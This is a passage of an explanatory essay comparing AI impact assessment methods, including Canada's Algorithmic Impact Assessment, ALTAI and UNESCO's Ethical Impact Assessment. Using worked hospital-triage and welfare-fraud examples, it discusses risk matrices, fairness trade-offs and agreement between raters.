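Mittelstadt argued that without these, shared principles conceal conflict. He called fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", which people can rationally interpret in conflicting ways. One person may think a fair triage tool gives every language group the same average wait, and another that it always puts the sickest patient first. They can sign the same declaration and discover their disagreement only when someone has to write the software. Agreeing on the principle doesn't justify either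 requirement, so whoever chooses one has to defend that choice separately.

This is a convincing explanation of the pattern in the comparative studies, but it slightly overstates the contrast with medicine. Mittelstadt concedes that doctors disagree about what health is, that hospitals also face financial pressure, and that principles have not fully succeeded in medicine. His argument is also mainly about developers. The triage tool's buyer is a hospital, whose doctors do have common aims, duties to patients and licences to lose, so the medical profession can supply some of what AI development lacks. A company that sells software for targeting advertisements has no such profession to rely on.

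Mittelstadt also cited evidence that codes of ethics do little by themselves. In one study, the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had little effect on software engineers' decisions. A review of research on professional codes found an effect only when organisations made a code part of their culture and enforced it. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats the claim that AI ethics documents have hardly changed how people design AI, but it cites Mittelstadt for this, so it adds little independent support.

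### Is a short common list still useful?

Shared principles can be defended as a starting point. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* looks for them to set minimum requirements for trustworthy AI, and Corrêa and colleagues want future regulation to incorporate the areas of consensus. Mittelstadt partly agrees. He thinks that shared principles can focus public debate, and that in medicine they provide a common language for identifying problems.

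The reply works fairly well for the triage tool. If the hospital used the five principles that Jobin found most common, it would identify all three harms in its original assessment. Avoiding harm covers the heart attack that the tool ranks too low, fairness covers the longer waits, and privacy covers a leak of records. Under transparency and responsibility, the hospital would also ask whether nurses can see the reasons for a ranking and who answers for a bad one. A hospital with no list might have checked only the tool's accuracy.

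The list doesn't help the hospital decide whether the waits deserve a 3 for severity, or whether to take the worst score or the average. It is also a poor guide to what the hospital may ignore. Sustainability appears in only 14 of Jobin's 84 documents, and when people asked Fjeld's team why it was not more prominent in their results, as they often did, the team replied that they had not found enough related material to make it a theme. That is a fair account of what the documents contain, but it doesn't justify leaving the tool's electricity use out of an assessment. A short list works best as a minimum that each assessor adds to.

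Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach to AI ethics could count as a success if a unified regulatory framework emerged from it and gave developers clear duties to users. Some principles have since entered law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* matches several with provisions of the EU's AI Act, such as the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. But it reaches a conclusion close to Mittelstadt's, that the guidelines converge on principles but not on how to apply them.

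His remedies included licences for developers of high-risk AI and detailed studies of systems in commercial use. The case studies seem easier to start with. Hospitals that assess triage tools could publish how they interpreted fairness, what they required of the vendor and what happened to waiting times. Later assessors would then have precedents to follow or reject, as doctors do.

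## How do the existing assessment models differ?

A hospital that wants more than a list of principles can choose from dozens of published assessment models. Most take an assessor through similar steps. They differ much more in how they use the assessor's answers, and some don't produce a rating.

### Older kinds of impact assessment

Governments and companies assessed dams, mines and databases long before anyone assessed AI. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) traces AI assessments to several older kinds, including environmental and human rights assessment. Three others are especially closely related to AI assessments.

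A privacy impact assessment tracks personal information through an organisation. Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno's *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* describes its usual elements, such as mapping the flow of information, checking it against the law and finding ways to reduce the risks. The hospital would trace a patient's answers from the nurse's screen to the vendor's servers. The result can depend on whose losses count. One template for smart electricity meters considers privacy either as a financial loss to the organisation or, from the individual's side, by how sensitive and identifiable the data are. A leak that causes a hospital very little financial loss might still lead to the patient losing a job.

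European law requires a version of this, the data protection impact assessment, for high-risk uses of personal data. The organisation that decides how to use the data must carry out the assessment and consider whether the use is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. An important purpose can therefore justify some intrusion. But if a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, however useful the system is.

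Social impact assessment examines how a project affects a community, including its income, health, housing and social ties. Consultants often carry it out for the developer, ideally with the community's involvement. Benefits can usually offset harms, for example when a mining company offers jobs and new houses to villagers who lose their land. For the triage tool, such an assessment might ask whether people who speak the local language poorly would stop coming to the emergency department.

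An ethical impact assessment evaluates whether a technology respects values such as autonomy, dignity and fairness, even where the law does not address the issue. A project team usually carries it out, sometimes with an ethicist or a committee. The ethical theory the team adopts determines whether benefits may offset harms.

A designer who combines these three methods therefore has to choose between different rules on offsetting. Choosing an assessor is easier, because in all three the organisation behind the project usually does the assessment or pays for it. Stahl and colleagues found that several AI assessment models include warnings about the resulting conflict of interest.

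### What 38 models have in common

Stahl and colleagues searched four academic databases and three search engines, and asked 242 organisations for assessments that might not be public. By September 2021 they had 181 documents. They discarded most of them, usually because the writers discussed AI assessment without explaining how to do it, or used AI to assess something else. That left 38 models, including Mantelero's. Sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies, five each from companies and civil society, and three from standards and professional bodies. Some were elaborate manuals and others short blog posts, so 38 probably overstates how many models a hospital could use as they are.

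The models' creators mostly present them as tools for self-assessment or risk management. They promise better systems, better-run organisations and protection for the public, and seldom mention penalties for failing to do an assessment. Stahl and colleagues point out that these purposes can conflict. A system may violate people's rights without being likely to harm the organisation, and an assessor whose job is to protect the organisation might then do nothing.

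The models vary widely in scope. Some cover AI in general, while others cover only machine learning or "automated decision systems", and many single out sectors such as healthcare or contested uses such as face recognition. The issues they address are more uniform. Human rights come up most often, with the review citing 21 documents that address them, compared with seven for safety and three for environmental effects. About half of the models refer to legal duties, most often under European data protection law.

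The models' recommendations on timing are also broadly similar. A buyer should assess a system before using it and preferably before buying it, a developer should start at the beginning of the project, and both should repeat the assessment. Only one model distinguished between short-, medium- and long-term risks.

The models typically use a questionnaire or checklist, followed by measures to reduce the harms. Many also involve affected people and outside experts. The questions often lead to scores, but Stahl and colleagues warn that grading "can be highly subjective". All the creators favour transparency, but some mean access to the source code and others mean a general explanation of how the system works.

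From these common features, Stahl and colleagues derived a baseline process. They allow organisations to skip or reorder steps. For the triage tool, it might go like this:

1. The hospital names someone responsible for the tool and someone responsible for the assessment, and describes what the tool does and whom it should benefit.
2. They ask whether it will affect people. If it only tidied up stock records, the assessment could end here.
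3. They identify the groups it affects and find representatives who can legitimately speak for them, including patients who need an interpreter. These people stay involved from then on.
4. They look for an existing assessment model that fits. If there is none, they list the possible problems and choose a way to measure each, such as the difference in waiting times between language groups.
5. They connect the assessment to procedures the hospital already has, such as its checks on patient safety.
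6. They collect the data, keep a log, and write a plan to deal with whatever they find.
7. They decide how much to publish, then monitor the tool and repeat the assessment when the technology, the law or the results change. This continues until the hospital retires the tool.

Two hospitals that followed these steps would share a procedure, but their results wouldn't be comparable, because each would choose its own measures and the process has no fixed scale, aggregation rule or threshold. Stahl and colleagues don't regard this as a great defect, since they think the aim is more to make an organisation reflect on its plans than to predict consequences precisely.

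The review concludes that nobody yet knows whether these assessments deliver the benefits their creators promise. Some effects of a system can be measured, though. Stahl and colleagues cite a study by Berk of a parole board that introduced machine-learning forecasts gradually, so cases with and without them could be compared. Berk examined whether the forecasts changed how many and which kinds of prisoners the board released, and how many the police later arrested. A hospital that introduced the triage tool gradually could compare waiting times in a similar way and check whether its assessment had predicted them.

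Skoric and colleagues view the same 38 models less favourably, and see a lack of coherence on key aspects. Both descriptions are fair, because the models share an outline of the process but differ in its details. Those differences will matter less to a hospital that only wants to get started than to a regulator who wants to compare hospitals.

Skoric and colleagues also reviewed how researchers judge privacy, environmental, health and human rights assessments, and used this review to draw up questions for judging an AI assessment. These include whether independent people carry it out, whether the organisation can abandon a system that proves too harmful, and whether the assessor must weigh the harm to each right against the system's benefits. The Danish Institute for Human Rights would presumably object to that weighing. Skoric and colleagues conclude that no single assessment fits every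 context and that people don't agree on what makes an assessment good.

Designers can still merge some of the models. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) describes a template, developed with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, that combines requirements from the EU's AI Act, the American NIST framework and ISO 42001, an international management standard. A common template makes reports easier to read side by side, even if their writers judge harm differently.

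### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments have to use a scored questionnaire when they automate administrative decisions. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
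| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

A department can earn up to 77 points on the mitigation questions, for measures such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal. If it earns at least 80% of these points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

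A Canadian hospital isn't a federal department, but anyone may reuse the tool. Suppose the triage tool gets 90 risk points, which is 53% of 169 and therefore Level III. If the hospital earns 62 mitigation points, just over 80%, its score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points it would have stayed at Level III. (These scores are invented.)

The level determines which duties apply, including how much human involvement a decision needs. Carrying out those duties doesn't lower the level. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and publishes the final result. The form asks about expected benefits, but they don't reduce the score.

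This model is the closest of the three to a common standard with comparable results. Every department uses the same questions, weights and thresholds, and a reader who disagrees with a result can look for the answers that produced it. But adding up the points can dilute a serious harm. In an artificial case, a system with the full 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would reach only 31%, or Level II. This shows how much the level depends on matters such as data handling, which is worth more points than impact.

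The tool also depends on honest and well-informed answers. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer.

Outside experts can correct such answers, but only above Level I. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), at least one expert reviews a Level II or III system, and at least two review a Level IV system. They start by checking the department's answers. The department chooses the reviewers, who must declare conflicts of interest. It must also publish the review or a summary.

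A department that rates its own system too favourably and is placed at Level I avoids the peer review that would have caught the mistake. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system used in processing claims, the department scored 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The mitigation score was too low to qualify for the deduction, but the system was still at Level I and needed no peer review. The low level may well be right, and because the result is public, anyone who doubts it can at least read the department's answers.

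Comparisons over time are harder because the tools change. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit research group, reports that the scoring has also changed and that the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress. Two systems assessed several years apart may therefore receive the same level but carry different risks.

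### The EU expert group's checklist

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines the following year with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) turns these requirements into questions about human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. According to the Commission, more than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of an earlier version. The group then shortened the list and removed some ambiguous adjectives.

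ALTAI is voluntary, and organisations may leave questions out or add their own. The experts suggest that a mixed team of developers, lawyers, managers, buyers and front-line staff answer the questions after assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights. The sample questions for that assessment cover discrimination by language, so the hospital would probably notice the longer waits early. Later it would have to consider whether nurses might rely on the tool too much and whether they could stop it safely.

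ALTAI gives the hospital no scale for rating how bad the waits are. One of its questions is whether the organisation has defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use, so the hospital has to set its own. The experts also decline to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

Ticking boxes isn't enough for ALTAI, though the European Commission calls it an "accessible and dynamic checklist". *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI and argues that the answers need reasons, such as why a designer chose one safeguard over another. A small hospital may lack the expertise in rights and cybersecurity to give those reasons. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) takes a related view, describing open-ended questions as a way to discover unexpected harms, and discussion around those questions as a chance for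 people to disagree.

The web version of ALTAI gives recommendations and a chart of how well the system meets each requirement, by the team's own account. The developers of a voice assistant for industry used it in *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*. Their system scored lowest on human oversight and on social and environmental well-being, but the tool made no recommendations for either. Partners in a European project on health technology found ALTAI reliable and easy to use, according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. The same paper mentions researchers elsewhere who weren't sure whether ALTAI's definitions covered their work, and who wanted a collection of past assessments to learn from.

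### UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for public officials who buy AI, so it suits the hospital's position better than the other two do. Officials can send some of the questions to bidders and use the answers to choose a supplier.

The officials first assess whether the project should go ahead. They explain why they need AI rather than a simpler method, and check that the system won't carry out social scoring or mass surveillance, which UNESCO's member states rejected in a 2021 recommendation. The recommendation also requires a human to have the final say in life-and-death decisions, which would include triage.

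The officials then work through seven areas, from safety to public understanding of AI. For each area they describe their safeguards and fill in one table of benefits and another of harms. They grade a harm's gravity, likelihood and remediability on four-point scales, and describe in words whom it affects and for how long. For the triage tool, part of the second table might look like this:

| Harm | Gravity | Remediability | Likelihood |
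|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks a heart attack too low | Catastrophic | Very low | Low |
| Patients who need an interpreter wait longer | Serious | Medium | High |

UNESCO's definitions help teams assign these grades. For instance, loss of life is catastrophic, a lasting loss of physical integrity is critical, and a temporary one is serious. But UNESCO calls severity "a relative and not an absolute concept" and encourages teams to explain their grades at length. Its guidance has no formula for combining the grades or subtracting benefits from harms. Officials may use proportionality to settle conflicts between principles, but no benefit can justify a violation of human rights.

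The officials also write down which events would make them stop the system immediately and which would call for an investigation. Because they set their own thresholds, this approach is less consistent than Canada's but more specific. For example, a hospital could promise to switch the tool off if it ranked a heart attack as minor, a rule that no general questionnaire would contain. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the completed assessment but doesn't require them to.

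| | Canada | ALTAI | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | The department, with outside review from Level II | A mixed team in the organisation | Public buyers, with answers from suppliers |
| Scale | Weighted points | The organisation defines its own risk levels | Four-point scales, with reasons |
| Aggregation rule | Adds the points, with a deduction for strong mitigation | Separate results for seven requirements | None |
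| Effect of benefits | None on the score | Left to the organisation | Separate table, within the limits of human rights |
| Threshold | Four levels with set duties | None | Forbidden uses, and stopping points the team chooses |
| Result | A number and a level | Reflection, with a chart and recommendations | A written report |

These results can't be converted into one another. Canada's Level II doesn't correspond to any shape on ALTAI's chart, and the UNESCO report could list a catastrophic harm for a system at either Level II or Level III. The three procedures are still compatible, and a hospital could use the UNESCO tables to work out its answers to the Canadian questions. The reverse would probably work less well, because a total of 90 points doesn't show who waits longer.

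### Why the lists of risks differ

Assessors tend to find the harms their questionnaire mentions, so the choice of risks to list affects the result. The first version of the AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in 2024, combined 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications. The team sorted them by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and into seven subject areas, such as discrimination, misinformation and failures of AI systems. The longer waits would count as an unintentional harm that AI causes after deployment, under discrimination. Assessors can use the database to look for gaps in a questionnaire, but it doesn't show which risks deserve most attention.

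*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used the repository as one of its sources. Raman, Madkour and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to help developers and governments decide which risks from advanced models nobody should accept. They first tried to reconcile the existing classifications, then gave up looking for what they call an "elusive universal taxonomy".

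Some of the differences that Raman and colleagues found between assessment models were only in wording. American guidance refers to "unacceptable" risk, the EU's AI Act to "systemic" risk, and an international scientific report to technical, misuse and societal risks, but they found similar outcomes in all three. Other differences depended on who was affected. When an AI model makes up facts, its developer may worry about its own reputation, and a company that builds on the model may worry about training data it can't inspect. A user may come to rely on false answers, and a newspaper may fear that the public will stop trusting the news.

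Raman and colleagues chose eight categories instead, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and economic disruption. Their November 2024 draft covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities, but they added wider social harms after workshops and new policy proposals drew attention to them. They left out environmental damage, which both ALTAI and UNESCO include, though they acknowledged that it matters.

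They were probably right not to wait for a perfect list, and they accept that a standard one would make assessments easier to compare. But their example of made-up facts is weaker evidence against a common list than they suggest. The four parties describe different consequences of the same fault, and a list could record the fault and its consequences separately. The vendor and the hospital could then agree that the triage tool misreads translated answers, while the vendor records a lost contract as the consequence and the hospital records a dangerous wait for its patients.

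## How do different values and models change a risk rating?

Two assessors can agree on how bad and how likely every harm is and still disagree about which system is safer. Suppose a welfare agency wants software that screens benefit claims for fraud, and a vendor offers two designs. Design X suspends payments as soon as a claim looks suspicious. Design Y first passes the claim to an official, together with a large file of personal data. Y wrongly suspends fewer people's payments, but it leaks private information more often and lets more fraud through. The agency's assessor scores each harm's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores.

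| Harm | Design X (severity × likelihood) | Design Y (severity × likelihood) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspension of benefits | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Breach of privacy | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Missed fraud | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

An assessor who adds up the scores will recommend X. Small changes in the method reverse this, and one of them reverses it back.

| Method | X | Y | Safer design |
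|---|---|---|---|
| Add all three scores | 20 | 22 | X |
| Add only the harms to individuals' rights | 14 | 13 | Y |
| Take the worst harm | 10 | 9 | Y |
| Add all three, but count suspension twice | 30 | 27 | Y |
| Take the worst harm, with suspension rated 4 for severity | 8 | 9 | X |

Leaving out missed fraud changes the benchmark. An assessor who starts from rights might say that fraud costs the treasury money but violates nobody's rights. Taking the worst harm changes the aggregation rule, and counting suspension twice changes the weights within it. In the last row, the assessor changes only the severity score for suspension, perhaps because most people whose benefits stop by mistake get the money back within weeks. That lowers X's worst score from 10 to 8, while Y's stays at 9 for missed fraud, so X again rates as less risky. If the agency has to act on any score of 10 or more, X needs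 changes when the severity of suspension is 5, but neither design does when it is 4.

The totals are close because I­ — the example needs them to be — and many real choices will be easier.

If Y also leaked less data and let less fraud through, it would get the best rating under every method in the table. Values and aggregation rules matter when each design is better on some harms and worse on others.

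The EU defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes several ways to read "combination". One is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds the results. Under a severity-first rule, the assessor discards the milder harms and then looks at how likely the others are. Under a probability-first rule, the assessor discards the less likely harms and then looks at how severe the others are.

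A severity-first assessor might consider only harms rated 4 or 5 for severity. That leaves wrongful suspension, which has a likelihood of 1 in Y and 2 in X, so Y is safer. A probability-first assessor might consider only harms with a likelihood of at least 3. X has none and Y has two, so X is safer. Gasiola and her co-authors think the severity-first reading fits the AI Act best, but both assessors could say they had combined severity with likelihood.

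### Is it legitimate to multiply the scores?

The 1 to 5 scales are ordinal, which means they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the assessor thinks each level of severity is twice as bad as the one below, and renumbers the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The harms stay in the same order, but X now scores 32 + 4 + 8 = 44 and Y scores 16 + 8 + 12 = 36, so Y becomes the safer design even when the assessor just adds up the scores.

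In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices, which are tables that convert ratings for frequency and severity into a priority level. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means a chance between 1% and 10%, and a severity of 2 means a loss between €100 and €1,000. A 1.1% chance of losing €110 and a 9% chance of losing €900 both score 2 × 2 = 4, although the first costs €1.21 on average and the second costs €81.

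A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, a simple matrix might rate a probability as high if it is above 50%, and a loss as high if it is above half of the maximum possible loss. A 40% chance of losing 35% of the maximum is low on both counts, so the matrix rates it as low risk. A 10% chance of losing 65% of the maximum is high on one count, so the matrix rates it as medium risk. But the expected loss is 14% of the maximum for the low-rated risk and 6.5% for the medium-rated one.

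Cox showed that such errors can make a matrix "worse than useless", meaning worse than a random choice, when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones frequent. This pattern is common in AI assessments, and the choice between X and Y partly fits it. Cox showed mathematically what can go wrong, but he didn't measure how often real AI assessments have gone wrong. He recommended using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements inside them.

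*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and proposes replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. But the numbers those methods need may not exist for AI. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that precise severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, and that it is safer to rank harms without assuming how far apart they are in severity.

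Money would be the obvious common unit, but Gasiola and colleagues consider it alien to rights such as freedom of expression, and the European Commission has said that it couldn't put a monetary value on the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights. Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on a violation of a right. In one case that Gasiola and colleagues mention, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to another country.

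Both sides have a point, but neither method solves the welfare agency's problem. A fully quantitative assessment would need a figure for how many privacy breaches are as bad as one wrongful suspension. A pure ranking doesn't need that figure, but it can't show whether X or Y is better overall, because each is better on at least one harm.

A likelihood score depends on which event the assessor has in mind, even though likelihood looks more objective than severity. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly stopping someone's benefits, a wrongful suspension is very unlikely in any one check. But if the agency runs 50,000 independent checks a year, the chance of at least one wrongful suspension is over 99%. Using the same data, an assessor rating a single check could score the likelihood 1, while another rating the whole year could score it 5.

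The rating for a rare harm also depends on how the assessor estimates its probability. Suppose the vendor tests 100 claims and finds no wrongful suspensions. An assessor who uses only the observed frequency estimates the probability at zero, which makes the risk zero however severe the harm is. An assessor who starts by treating every possible rate as equally plausible gets 1 in 102, or about 1%. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by collecting little data, which they call "risk hacking". They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which seems sensible because a reader would at least see when the result depends on the interpretation.

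### Two tests of fairness that conflict

Assessors can also disagree because one word covers several tests. Most people would want a fraud tool to be fair to different groups of claimants. One test of fairness is whether a flag means the same thing in every group, so that the same share of flagged people have really committed fraud. Another is whether honest people run the same risk of a flag whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a tool usually can't pass both. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into flagged and unflagged:

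FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group that has committed fraud.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have committed fraud.
- **FNR**, the false-negative rate, is the share of fraudsters whom the tool fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of honest people whom the tool flags.

Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, but the base rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. The identity then gives a false positive rate of 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.7 = 7.8% for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.7 = 17.5% for group B.

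| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 100 | 200 |
| Fraudsters flagged (70%) | 70 | 140 |
| Honest people flagged (as many again, since half of all flags are wrong) | 70 | 140 |
| Honest people in total | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 70/900 = 7.8% | 140/800 = 17.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A. The agency could lower group B's false-positive rate to 7.8% while keeping flags equally reliable, but the tool would miss about 69% of the fraud in that group instead of 30%. This conflict would disappear only if both groups had the same fraud rate or the tool made perfect predictions.

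Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were broadly right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

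*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to ProPublica's kind of test because false-positive rates depend heavily on who is in the group, which makes them a poor guide to how well the group is doing. Suppose the agency starts screening another 800 honest people in group B, with claims so simple that the tool never flags them. The group's false-positive rate falls from 17.5% to 140/1,600 = 8.75%, but the tool still flags the same 140 honest people.

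This is a good reason not to make equal false-positive rates a goal in themselves, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because those 140 people may lose their benefits. The base rates may also be misleading. If officials have investigated group B more often, they will have found more of its fraud, which may explain some of the difference between 10% and 20%.

The choice of test can change a rating more than anything in the comparison of X and Y. If discrimination has a severity of 4, an assessor who checks only whether flags are equally reliable might give it a likelihood of 1, for a score of 4. One who compares honest claimants might give it a likelihood of 5, for a score of 20. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, so the identity can show the trade-offs of each test but can't determine which to use.

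### Hundreds of measures, few thresholds

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, drawn from 257 computing papers. Fairness accounts for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. The other seven principles in the study, including dignity and responsibility, share about 10%. An assessor therefore has hundreds of ways to measure fairness but very few to measure dignity.

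Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed what the threshold should be. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component, such as a model, to harm that users later experienced. Most of the papers date from before 2024 and come from computing venues, so the collection probably misses newer tests of general-purpose models and measures from other fields. Still, the lack of thresholds is a serious problem for anyone turning a measurement into a score from 1 to 5.

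Even with a precise threshold, a rating can depend on which outcome the assessor measures. One rule of thumb they mention requires the selection rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged one. If being left alone counts as selection, the tool in the example above passes, because it leaves alone 72% of group B and 86% of group A, a ratio of 84%. But it flags 28% of group B and 14% of group A, so people in group B are twice as likely to face suspicion. An assessor who compares how many people are left alone will see a tolerable difference, while one who compares how many are flagged will see a large one.

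A shared threshold can also have different effects on different versions of a system. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment on AI in public services in which the same threshold for sending outputs to review flagged 0.9% of them in one configuration and 41.0% in another. The exact range may not be reliable because of a limitation in how the researchers extracted the scores. Still, a regulator who required every agency to use the same threshold couldn't assume they were all being equally careful.

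### Do assessors give the same scores?

So far the assessors have disagreed because they used different methods. Some studies have given several people the same method and material, and the results vary a great deal.

The most discouraging results come from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four AI models had given to invented users in distress. The psychiatrists had detailed five-point scales, and they practised and discussed their differences in a 90-minute training session. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written each answer.

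The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood; by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Disagreement was greater for answers about suicide and hallucinations than for those about attention deficit disorder.

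Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists understood the scales but had different ideas of good care, so more training might not have made their ratings agree. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third emphasised cultural context, and gave high marks for setting boundaries only if the AI explicitly reminded users that it was not a professional. The first psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 out of 5 for boundaries, and the third gave 163 of them a 2.

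The psychiatrists' severity and likelihood scores were also closely correlated, at 0.91. The psychiatrists seem to have formed one overall impression of risk and recorded it twice. Multiplying the two scores would mostly square that impression, which is another reason to be careful with severity × likelihood.

These figures come from only three raters, who judged single answers without the history a psychiatrist would normally have. The intraclass correlation can also be low when most of the answers are similar, even if the raters' scores are close, and the average deviation in this study was only about half a point. But half a point can matter, since one point of severity was enough to change the verdict in the comparison of X and Y.

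Agreement was much better in two studies of security. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed threats to a payment system for AI agents. They answered 21 narrower questions about each threat instead of choosing a severity level themselves, and a formula turned their answers into a level. That level matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 ratings.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a published guide to score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched in 18 of 30 cases and were within one point of each other in 29. They tended to disagree when a project's documents described a safeguard but no file showed that the developers enforced it. A rule to give the lower score in doubtful cases settled these disagreements.

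AI judges show a similar pattern. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) measured how far AI models agreed when they scored the risks of medical answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.71 for risks with explicit verbal signs, such as a stated dose. It was 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication, both of which require clinical judgement.

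The studies differ too much in subject and statistics to compare directly, but together they suggest that assessors agree more when the questions are narrow and factual. The welfare agency could therefore ask how many weeks a person goes without income, whether the person gets the money back, and how many of the people affected have dependent children, instead of asking how severe a wrongful suspension is. Two assessors would probably give similar answers to these narrower questions.

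Someone still has to decide how many weeks without income count as a 5. A formula can produce consistent ratings because its designer has made that decision for everybody, but people who disagree with the decision will also disagree with the ratings. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between people who classified harms but did not remove it, partly because those people had different cultural and personal experiences.

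Some disagreement over risk ratings comes from misunderstanding the questions. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a large company classify their own AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Several considered how someone might misuse a system when the question was about its intended use, which often led to the wrong classification. In a second group of 67, who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. The study didn't test whether two people would classify the same system alike, but clearer wording would presumably help them agree.

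None of these experiments had independent teams carry out a full impact assessment of the same system, from choosing the harms to deciding whether to use the system. Even the good results in security come from a late stage, after someone had chosen what to score.

### What 272 experts disagreed about

A larger panel can show what kind of disagreement remains after discussion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. This was a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The experts considered 24 types of risk over the next five years. To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

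The way the researchers summarised these answers affects how the risks compare. Assuming that nobody takes additional precautions, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and false information 3.44. But they put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. A government that ranks risks by average severity would rate the two about the same, while one that worries mainly about catastrophes would rate dangerous capabilities higher.

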